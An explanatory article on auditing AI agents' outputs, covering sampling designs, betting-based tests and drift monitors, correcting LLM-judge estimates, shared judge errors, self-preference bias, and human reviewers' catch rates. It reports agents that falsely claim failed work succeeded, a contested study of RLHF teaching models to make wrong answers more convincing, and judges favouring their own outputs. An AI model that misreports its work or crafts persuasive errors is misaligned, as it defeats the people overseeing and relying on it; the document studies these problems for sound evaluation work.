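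Equal and proportional division performed about the same in this study, unlike in the one by Choi and colleagues. This is probably because Liu and colleagues made four of their five strata the same size, so the two rules gave more similar allocations.

For the company with 10,000 outputs, a 23% reduction would save 46 checks a week, or nearly eight hours of the reviewer's time, but it would require 100,000 runs of a cheaper agent. That might be worthwhile for short replies but probably not for research reports. Liu and colleagues tested only questions with definite answers, and they note that open-ended work is harder because the grading is uncertain.

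### Choosing each check from the results so far

A reviewer who finds two bad invoices will want to check more. Ordinary significance tests don't account for this, or for stopping when the answer seems clear. Someone who recalculates such a test after every check and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that permits both. The test is "anytime-valid", meaning that its conclusion holds no matter when the reviewer stops. The reviewer first sets a standard, such as a 90% pass rate for every group that makes up at least 5% of the work. The test treats each check as a bet that some group falls short of the standard, and keeps a score that starts at 1.

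1. The reviewer chooses a group, using anything learned so far.
2. Before seeing the next result, the reviewer names a lower pass rate that the group might have, such as 70%.
3. The reviewer draws one output at random from the group and grades it.
4. If the output fails, the score is multiplied by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If it passes, the score is multiplied by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.
5. If the score has reached 20, the reviewer stops and concludes that at least one group is below the standard. Otherwise the reviewer goes back to the first step.

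Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 70% pass rate divided by its probability at a 90% pass rate. If the group passes exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If the group does better, the score tends to shrink. When all groups meet the 90% standard, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however the groups to check are chosen. If a group really passes only 70% of the time, the score typically reaches 20 after about 20 checks.

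The draw within each group must be random, and the reviewer must make the bet before seeing the grade. Tax summaries are only 0.5% of the batch, so they would count as a group only if the reviewer had set a lower minimum group size at the start. The result establishes that a weak group exists, but it does not estimate how weak that group is or how good the batch is on average.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues improve the basic version by updating the lower pass rate as results come in and spreading the bets over different starting points, so that losses from an early search through good groups don't cancel later evidence. This combination detected weak groups most often in their experiments.

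Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. The reviewer has to set a search budget in advance, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before that budget runs out, because the next few checks might have found a weak group. Even then, a pass means only that this reviewer's way of searching didn't find one. In simulations with a weak group in chemistry, auditors with fixed plans often passed the flawed system. An auditor given the weak group at the start needed only 15 to 25 checks to detect it, which is a good reason to ask someone who knows the work where to look.

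They also tried the method on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the ones with low accuracy. The test replayed notes that people had already labelled, so it does not show how well a human reviewer would choose which outputs to check.

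### Watching for change

A new model or a rewritten prompt can make last week's sample out of date, and companies don't always know when this has happened. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note that updates to AI products are often unannounced. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, they use a similar betting method to detect a change in a stream of outputs.

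The monitor compares each new output with a reference set from before any change. It might ask whether a reply tells the customer to telephone. If 10% of the reference replies do, a new reply that does so counts as 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and one that doesn't counts as 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Writing this difference as r_t and the size of the bet as λ, the score after output t is

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λr_t)

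r_t averages zero if nothing has changed, but if such replies become more common, its average is positive and the score compounds. The added 1 starts a new bet with every output, since the change could begin at any point. It also makes the score rise gradually even without a change, so every monitor of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least about 1,000 outputs. A company with 10,000 outputs a week could average as many as ten false alarms a week, and would want a much higher threshold.

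The monitor can revise its question as outputs arrive, since nobody knows in advance which question will reveal the next change. In one experiment, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed questions from the reviews, soon arrived at one about ambiance, and detected the change faster than monitors with fixed measures. Reference sets of 30 items were enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate.

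The next test used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe, from 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors again responded faster than the fixed ones. One of them showed that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure the drafts or remove irrelevant content, and many of the doctors reported that the notes had improved. An alarm is therefore a reason to check new outputs, but it doesn't show that they are worse. A monitor that looks only at the text could also miss a real failure. For example, if an agent starts using an old price list, its replies may look exactly as they did before.

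Old records are also a poor guide to situations that the previous agent never encountered. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) point out that collecting more of the same records can't fix this, so they add trials aimed at the missing situations. They tested this on simulated control tasks and driving data, but a company about to change its prompt could do the same with a set of unusual requests.

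### How long old checks remain useful

Deng studied how recent checks must be for a company to rely on them. A company may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when a customer disputes it. Bugs in code can similarly go unnoticed until after release. Deng proves that old results and current risk scores can't by themselves guarantee the current error rate. The records up to today could be identical whether the payments now being approved are all sound or all fraudulent, so any guarantee also requires an assumption about how fast things change.

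Deng's procedure requires that every case in the group under review have the same known chance of a random audit, including cases that look safe. It counts only audits whose outcomes are known. Before seeing the errors, the company decides how far back to look, because otherwise it could choose a period that leaves out a bad week. It also decides in advance how much the error rate might rise per day, multiplies this by the average age of the audits, and adds the result to the sample's upper limit on the error rate. It automates the decision only if the total is no higher than the acceptable error rate.

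In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audits contained 85 errors, which gave an upper limit of 1.91% on the error rate, against an acceptable rate of 2%. The company could approve these payments automatically if it assumed that the error rate had not changed since the audits. But the audits were 15 days old on average, so if the company assumed a rise of more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, it would have had to review the payments manually.

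If all 200 of the reviewer's checks are clean, the error rate could still be up to 1.5%. If the company accepts 2% and assumes that the rate may rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, it can rely on those checks for five weeks. After a change of model, that assumption would no longer be reasonable, and the reviewer would need a new sample. Pooling checks from several weeks gives a larger sample, but the checks are older on average, so a longer record isn't always better.

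The size of the allowance is a judgement, and it greatly affects how many decisions can be automated. In one of Deng's datasets, the company could automate 84% of decisions with no allowance for change, but only 5% with a daily allowance of 0.05 points. Deng simulated the audits on public data, so these figures show how sensitive the method is to the allowance, not what a real fraud department would achieve.

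Raising the audit rate can reduce the total review work at first and then increase it. In the same dataset, people had to review 27% of payments when the company audited 5% at random, because there was too little evidence to automate the rest. The total fell to 23% at an audit rate of 10%, but rose to 38% at a rate of 30% because audits took up most of the reviewers' time.

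## Grading every output automatically

The reviewer checks only 200 of the week's 10,000 outputs, but software can grade all of them. When grading requires judgement, companies can use an automated judge, a language model that grades outputs against written criteria. The judge makes mistakes too, so people still have to grade some of the same outputs to measure how often it is wrong.

### Fixed checks, rubrics, judges and people

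Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents recommends grading with ordinary code wherever possible, with a model where the work needs more flexibility, and with people sparingly, mainly to check the model's grading. When a support agent handles a refund, for example, code can confirm that the database lists the refund as processed and that the agent verified the customer's identity. A model then grades what code can't, such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because one layer may catch a failure that another misses.

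Fixed checks cost little to run and produce the same result every time, but they cover only what their author foresaw. They can pass unusable code and fail good work. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. Fixing these faults and running the model in a less restrictive setup raised the score to 95%. Anthropic therefore doesn't trust a score until somebody has read some of the transcripts.

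A judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria for the output. Anthropic suggests grading each aspect of the work with a separate judge, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, avoids model judges by default because they change between releases, they are too lenient to separate nearly correct work from correct work, and anyone can rerun a code check for free. For work that code can't grade, such as rendered scenes, it asks a model narrow questions, such as whether an orange circle like a sun appears in the top-left corner of a window. Code then combines the answers into a score.

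Writing the rubric is hard because people often don't know their criteria until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to extract well-known names from tweets. Two of them began with the rule that every name must be a proper noun, then relaxed it to "most" after seeing the outputs. Others added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. The paper calls these changes criteria drift. People can also use the same words for different standards. One participant who wanted no hashtags meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both of them the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second.

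That study had only nine volunteers and used a model that is long obsolete, but the difficulty comes from the people, not the model. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, still warn against generic metrics and full automation before anyone has looked at the data. They sell a course on the subject, but they base the warning on work with more than 50 companies. A reviewer can reduce the problem by reading a few dozen outputs before writing the rubric and regrading the earliest ones once the criteria have settled. Otherwise, the judge will sometimes seem wrong only because the reviewer's standard has changed.

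### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that only accepts or rejects. The correct-acceptance rate, s, is the share of correct outputs it accepts. The false-acceptance rate, a, is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Suppose s is 95%, a is 40%, and 80% of a batch of 10,000 outputs are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
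| Incorrect outputs | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The judge accepts 84% of the batch, and 9.5% of what it accepts is wrong. The company sees only the bottom row, but it can work back to the true share of correct outputs, θ, if it knows s and a. The judge's acceptance rate, q, combines the correct outputs it accepts with the incorrect ones:

q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

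θ = (q − a) / (s − a)

which here is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It corrects the total but doesn't identify any of the 800 failures that the judge accepted.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true share is below a/(a + 1 − s) and too low when it is above. For this judge, the threshold is 89%. If 95% of the batch were correct, the judge would accept only about 92%, because it would reject 475 good outputs and accept 200 bad ones.

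In practice s and a are estimates from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²

where n is the number of outputs the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the calibration set. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. A small gap between s and a makes all three terms worse.

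In simulations with s = 0.9, a = 0.3 and 200 calibration labels, their 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is favourable because the judge accepts 30% of all outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, so the estimate is near zero and the interval can't extend below zero. In the batch above, combining the judge's grades on 10,000 outputs with a random calibration set of 200 gives a margin of about 7.5 points either way. Using the judge makes the estimate less precise, since the same 200 human grades, treated as an ordinary random sample, would give a margin of 5.5 points.

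This happens because the correction formula uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates. It leaves out the most direct evidence in a random sample, which is how many outputs people graded as correct.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses that evidence. The reviewer grades a random sample from the batch, measures the average difference between the human grades and the judge's, and adds it to the judge's acceptance rate for the whole batch:

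θ = q + average of (human grade − judge's grade)

Each grade is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In the example, people accept 80% of the sample and the judge accepts 84%, so the estimate is 84% minus 4 points, or 80%. With 200 human grades, the margin of error is about 4.8 points, slightly smaller than with direct checking.

Prediction-powered inference needs a representative sample. Suppose the company reuses an old calibration set in which half the outputs were wrong. The judge would have accepted 67.5% of that set, 17.5 points more than people did. Subtracting 17.5 points from 84% would give an estimate of 66.5% for a batch that is 80% correct. The correction formula would still give 80%, because s is measured only on correct outputs and a only on incorrect ones, so the share of correct outputs in the calibration set doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.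 A reviewer who can grade a new random sample every week needs that protection less and is usually better off with prediction-powered inference.

Even then, the simple version can be less precise than direct checking. If 95% of the batch is correct, its margin of error with 200 human grades is about 3.6 points, compared with 3.0 for direct checking, because most of the judge's rejections are mistakes. A weighted version relies on the judge only as far as its grades correlate with the human ones. In the ideal case, it makes each human grade count as 1/(1 − ρ²) grades, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of grades. Here ρ² is about 0.2, so 200 human grades give the same precision as 250 would with direct checking. Choi and colleagues point out that estimating the weight from few human grades can add considerable uncertainty.

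*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Why an accurate judge may save nothing

Choi and colleagues measured how often using a judge reduces human work. Eight models judged one another's answers on two multiple-choice tests, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each test. For each pair, the researchers compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed for direct random checking at the same precision. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

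Many of the judges were less useful than their accuracy suggested. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro correctly. But a judge that accepted every answer would have provided no information and still been right 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly. Calibrating Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. The judge was right 89% of the time and reduced the number of labels needed by about 31%. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of incorrect ones.

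Accuracy is a poor guide because it mixes s and a in proportion to how much of the work is correct. When failures are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still be right nearly all the time. According to Lee and colleagues' formulas, a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect outputs has to be right about 89% of the time to beat direct checking when 80% of the work is correct, and about 96% of the time when 95% is correct. If such a judge is right less than about 85% of the time, it never beats direct checking, however much of the work is correct.

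Choi and colleagues' comparison also assumes an ideal calibration set. For the batch with 80% correct, a margin of error of 5 points would take about 400 labels, of which about 145 should be for incorrect outputs. The reviewer can't take those 145 from the outputs the judge rejected, because the judge would then appear never to accept a wrong one. Finding them by random sampling means checking more than 700 outputs, whereas direct checking reaches the same margin with about 250.

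These results concern the correction formula and multiple-choice questions, so they may not apply to agents' work. A judge has to solve a multiple-choice problem to grade the answer, but it can find some errors in an agent's spreadsheet by looking for broken formulas. However, a report can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

### Judges tested on agents' work

Judges are most accurate when they are given specific criteria and the relevant evidence. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones for particular users, reports that its judge agreed with human graders on task success in 97 of 100 runs, though only one person graded each run. In *MBABench* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, the judge matched 92% of 408 expert annotations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect work equal weight, was 88%. That implies a gap between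 s and a of 76 points, far better than GPT-5.5's 44 on MMMU-Pro. Even so, a judge that is right on 88% of correct work and 88% of incorrect work would reduce the number of labels needed under the correction formula only if between 24% and 76% of the work were correct.

The largest of these tests, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), compared six judging methods with five models on 931 phone-agent runs, about half of them successful. A simple prompt with 48 screenshots from the run was right up to 90.9% of the time, and more elaborate methods did no better. Showing the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Pairs of human graders agreed on 88.4% of the runs before discussing them, so the judges may not have much room to improve.

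Human disagreement limits judges on other tasks too, because a judge can't be much more reliable than the standard it applies. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, two people agreed on 89.6% of criteria and a judge agreed with a person on 89.9%. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to choose the better of two research reports written by agents. Two experts chose the same report 58% of the time, and the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, though the test used only ten pairs of reports.

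A judge can also agree with an expert overall but grade one aspect of the work poorly. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared a judge's scores with a patent attorney's on drafts written by agents. The correlation was 0.72 overall but only 0.10 for the strength of the patent's claims. *BenGER* (2026), which grades answers to problems in German law, found that GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human reviewer on answers written by people. It failed the same test on answers written by models, where its grades were compared with one expert's. A company that calibrates its judge on employees' old work could therefore overestimate how well the judge grades agents' work.

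Judges do worst on work that an agent wrongly reports as done. Advani gave five judges a mix of real successes and failures that a customer-service agent had reported as successes, and measured how often each judge rated a random failure as more suspicious than a random success. Guessing would score 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. Simple classifiers trained on the wording of the agents' messages reached 83% on new tasks. For the same number of flags, they found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The five judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, and the classifiers need labelled failures from the same kind of work, which a company may not have.

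Advani concludes that confident closing messages mislead judges, but this may depend on the task. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly showed or withheld a coding agent's final message and found no detectable effect on how often judges accepted failed code. Those judges could read the code itself, whereas someone judging a customer-service conversation may have little except the agent's word that a refund went through. Looking up the refund in the database is a better check than having a judge read the conversation.

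### When the agent changes

A company that calibrates its judge once and reuses the results can get misleading comparisons between agent versions, because even a fixed judge's error rates can change with the work it grades. Li tested this on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software faults and automated tests grade the fixes. The study used three judges to compare 20 pairs of successive agent versions on 250 problems. Applying the old version's s and a to the new version's work raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

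Suppose 80% of an agent's work is correct both before and after an update, but the new agent's failures are more plausible, so the judge accepts 50% of them instead of 40%. The judge's overall acceptance rate rises from 84% to 86%. Using the old acceptance rates for correct and incorrect work, the correction formula estimates that 83.6% of the work is correct, a false improvement of 3.6 points. The formula divides the 2-point change by the gap between those two rates, so the false improvement is larger when the judge is weaker.

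Li found that judges accepted a larger share of the code that failed tests when it came from more capable agents, even on the same problems. Part of the increase could come from errors in the tests, since they sometimes fail good code and a stronger agent may write more of it. Li uses the test results as a reference standard without assuming they are always right, and no independent person has yet reviewed the code. In separate customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official grading ignored.

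The safest response to an update is to have people grade some of the new outputs. With new human labels on 80 tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's interval for the difference between versions by only 5%, so nearly all the information came from those labels.

### Judges that make the same mistakes as the agent

A judge is least useful when it shares the agent's mistaken belief. If both treat every wire transfer as international, the judge will accept the misclassified transfers and may reject the correct ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from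 different companies. In the same study, using one model's answers to grade the others overrated models weaker than that model and underrated stronger ones.

The obvious remedy is a judge from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models on claims known to be true or false. They calculate how often two judges both accept a false claim as

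a₁a₂ + ρ √(a₁(1 − a₁) a₂(1 − a₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are the judges' false-acceptance rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the models' verdicts it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These verdicts came from small classifiers that read the models' internal activity. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers, the overall rate was higher, at 13.3%.

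The formula shows why family matters so little. If two judges each accept 40% of failures and their errors are independent, both will accept 16%. With a correlation of 0.36 both accept 25%, and with 0.26 they accept 22%. Replacing the second judge with one that accepts only 20% of failures would reduce this to 15%, even at the higher correlation. A company choosing a second judge should therefore look first at how accurate it is on the company's own work. Requiring both judges to accept an output also increases the number of correct outputs that are rejected.

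Larger panels have the same limit as the copies of one model discussed earlier. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli chose questions on which people often disagree, so the figures may overstate the problem for clearer tasks. In *SLR-Eval*, which used more concrete criteria, combining nine verdicts raised agreement with one human reviewer from 91.3% to 92.4% and with the other from 88.5% to 89.7%.

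Giving the judge different evidence may help more than using a different model as the judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent and a judge that agree because both relied on the same out-of-date source, and argues that a judge adds most when it reads something the agent didn't use. In the tax summaries, a rubric that states this year's rate would let a judge catch the error even if it would otherwise use the old rate. A fixed check could also catch the error without a model.

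Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A judge that accepts both must have made a mistake. The method gives a minimum for the errors that two judges share, but it misses every case in which both accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

### Judges that favour their own kind

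Judges also tend to overrate work by their own model or its relatives. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that a program can verify. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failed criterion in its own code as in code from an unrelated model. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall; 97% of its verdicts were correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. On simple instructions, such as not using commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a clear preference.

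Self-preference may come partly from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism, because a model that wrote faulty code after misunderstanding the problem will probably misunderstand it again when grading. Pombal and colleagues also found the bias in medical conversations, where criteria such as tone are more subjective, and it shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. Not every judge favoured its own answers, and the two Llama models graded theirs more harshly.

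Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a model from favouring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. The models favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers without a rubric, so the rubric wasn't the cause.

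The evidence is mixed on whether scoring criteria separately reduces a judge's self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that having the judge assess several aspects of an answer separately cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more bias when the judge was given one criterion at a time than when it was given them all together. In their study, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the agent's. This adds little expense and avoids self-preference bias, even if it barely reduces the errors that all models share.

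### What a judge can do with every output

The case for grading every output is much stronger when the grades are used to choose which outputs a person reads. In the usual week, 500 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong. A judge that accepts 95% of correct outputs (s = 0.95) and 40% of wrong ones (a = 0.40) rejects 775 outputs, 300 of them wrong. A reviewer who uses all 200 checks on rejected outputs will find about 77 failures, compared with about 10 in a random sample of all outputs.

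A judge also covers rare kinds of work that a sample can miss. If it catches 60% of failures, it will reject about 30 of the 50 faulty tax summaries. In a table of results by type of work, that 60% rejection rate would stand out against an average of under 8%. This works only if the judge can check the tax rate. If it can't, it may accept all 50, and the table would then show no rejections for tax summaries, making them look like the best work of the week.

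Ranking requires less accuracy from a judge than estimating quality does. In *Vibe Patenting*, the judge's scores for figure quality were systematically higher than the attorney's, but they still tracked which drafts had better figures. Wang and colleagues found that more accurate judges also ranked agents more faithfully. A ranking is less trustworthy once agents revise their work to raise their scores, because, as *Vibe Patenting* points out, a higher score doesn't establish that a professional would see an improvement.

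The judge's verdicts can also divide the batch into two strata, accepted outputs and rejected ones. Here Neyman allocation would assign about 156 checks to accepted outputs and 44 to rejected ones. The reviewer would find about 20 failures, twice as many as in a plain random sample, and the margin of error would fall from 3.0 points to 2.4, the same as with 320 random checks. The estimate doesn't use values for s and a, so neither a poor judge nor a change in the agent would bias it.

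## How well people catch the errors put in front of them

Every estimate so far, including those that use an automated judge, depends on a person deciding whether an output is correct. A person's catch rate is the share of failures they detect. Missed failures make the estimated error rate too low. They also enter any calibration set as correct work, so an automated judge that rejects them will seem wrong.

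### Rare errors

Psychologists have studied catch rates most closely in visual search, where a person scans an image for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect now called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold.

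The effect also seems to occur among experts doing their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to someone expecting to find them.

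The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, because it should have made the radiologists less careful there, since no patient depended on them.

People looking for rare targets also raise fewer false alarms. Cox notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026) that this suggests they want stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

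People are more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, as well as when targets overall are rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees wrong totals every day might overlook an invented quotation that turns up once a month.

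Taking a majority vote among several reviewers can cause more errors to be missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and the majority vote of seven students missed more. Voting makes the reviewers' more common answer even more likely to prevail. If each of three independent reviewers has a 40% chance of catching a failure, at least two of them will catch it only 35% of the time.

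### From images to documents and code

None of these tasks is much like reviewing a research report or a code change. A searcher usually knows what the target looks like, but a failure in a report might be a missing section or a figure that contradicts its source. A code reviewer can also run the program. Even in image searches, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

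Checking identity documents is a little closer to office work, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare. The paper also describes how people can find too many examples of a rare category when the category is vague. Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, and as blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. A reviewer who sees few bad customer replies might likewise start to reject replies for small faults of tone, while still missing the occasional wrong price.

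Some of the prevalence effect may come from a sensible decision about effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs containing planted errors. Its instructions counted each lookup of a figure as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. The reviewer looked up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. Its catch rate was 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment did not test people, but a person who expects clean work has the same reason to check less of it.

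It is therefore reasonable to expect some prevalence effect in document and code review, though its size is unknown. Such an effect would distort comparisons between samples with different error rates. In the earlier example, 200 random outputs contained about 10 failures, and 200 outputs that the judge had rejected contained about 77. A reviewer with the radiologists' two catch rates would find 7 of the 10 and 68 of the 77, which would make the judge look better at locating failures than it is. Mixing the two samples and hiding which sample each output came from would remove most of the difference in catch rates.

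### Persuasive mistakes

Agents' errors also come with explanations, which may make a wrong answer look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. In this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model receives a reward for answers that people approve of, or that an automatic stand-in predicts they would.

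Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge answers about a long passage, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge Python programs, with ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the model was right. On tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. People spent as long judging the model's work after training as before. After training, the model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

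Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The code cut the reading task's passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward answers only for how right they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

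The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human judges, and its results still show how people judge wrong answers of varying persuasiveness. Even before the training, the judges accepted 30% to 47% of the models' wrong answers. The models were small and are now very old. The judges were also under time pressure, with ten minutes per program, but the reviewer in this example has the same amount of time for each output.

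### Reviewing with an AI's assessment in view

A company that already runs an automated judge may want to show the reviewer the judge's verdicts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents extracted the data with only small human audits, so the averages are a poor guide to any one task. But they suggest that a person who reviews a judge's verdicts won't necessarily improve on a good judge.

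One reason may be that people let many of the AI's mistakes pass. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, with a warning that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants disagreed with 44% of the changed scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. They disagreed with 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale.

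Experts who didn't object to the AI's score usually didn't adopt it either. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was false and 17% where it was about right. Giving their own score before seeing the AI's may have protected them, but the experiment had no group that saw the AI's score first. It also covered only 12 videos and used criteria on which the experts often disagreed.

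Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied people who had not recorded their own verdict before the AI gave its assessment. They asked 71 students to provoke failures in a shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half started with the agents. One agent suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted a report.

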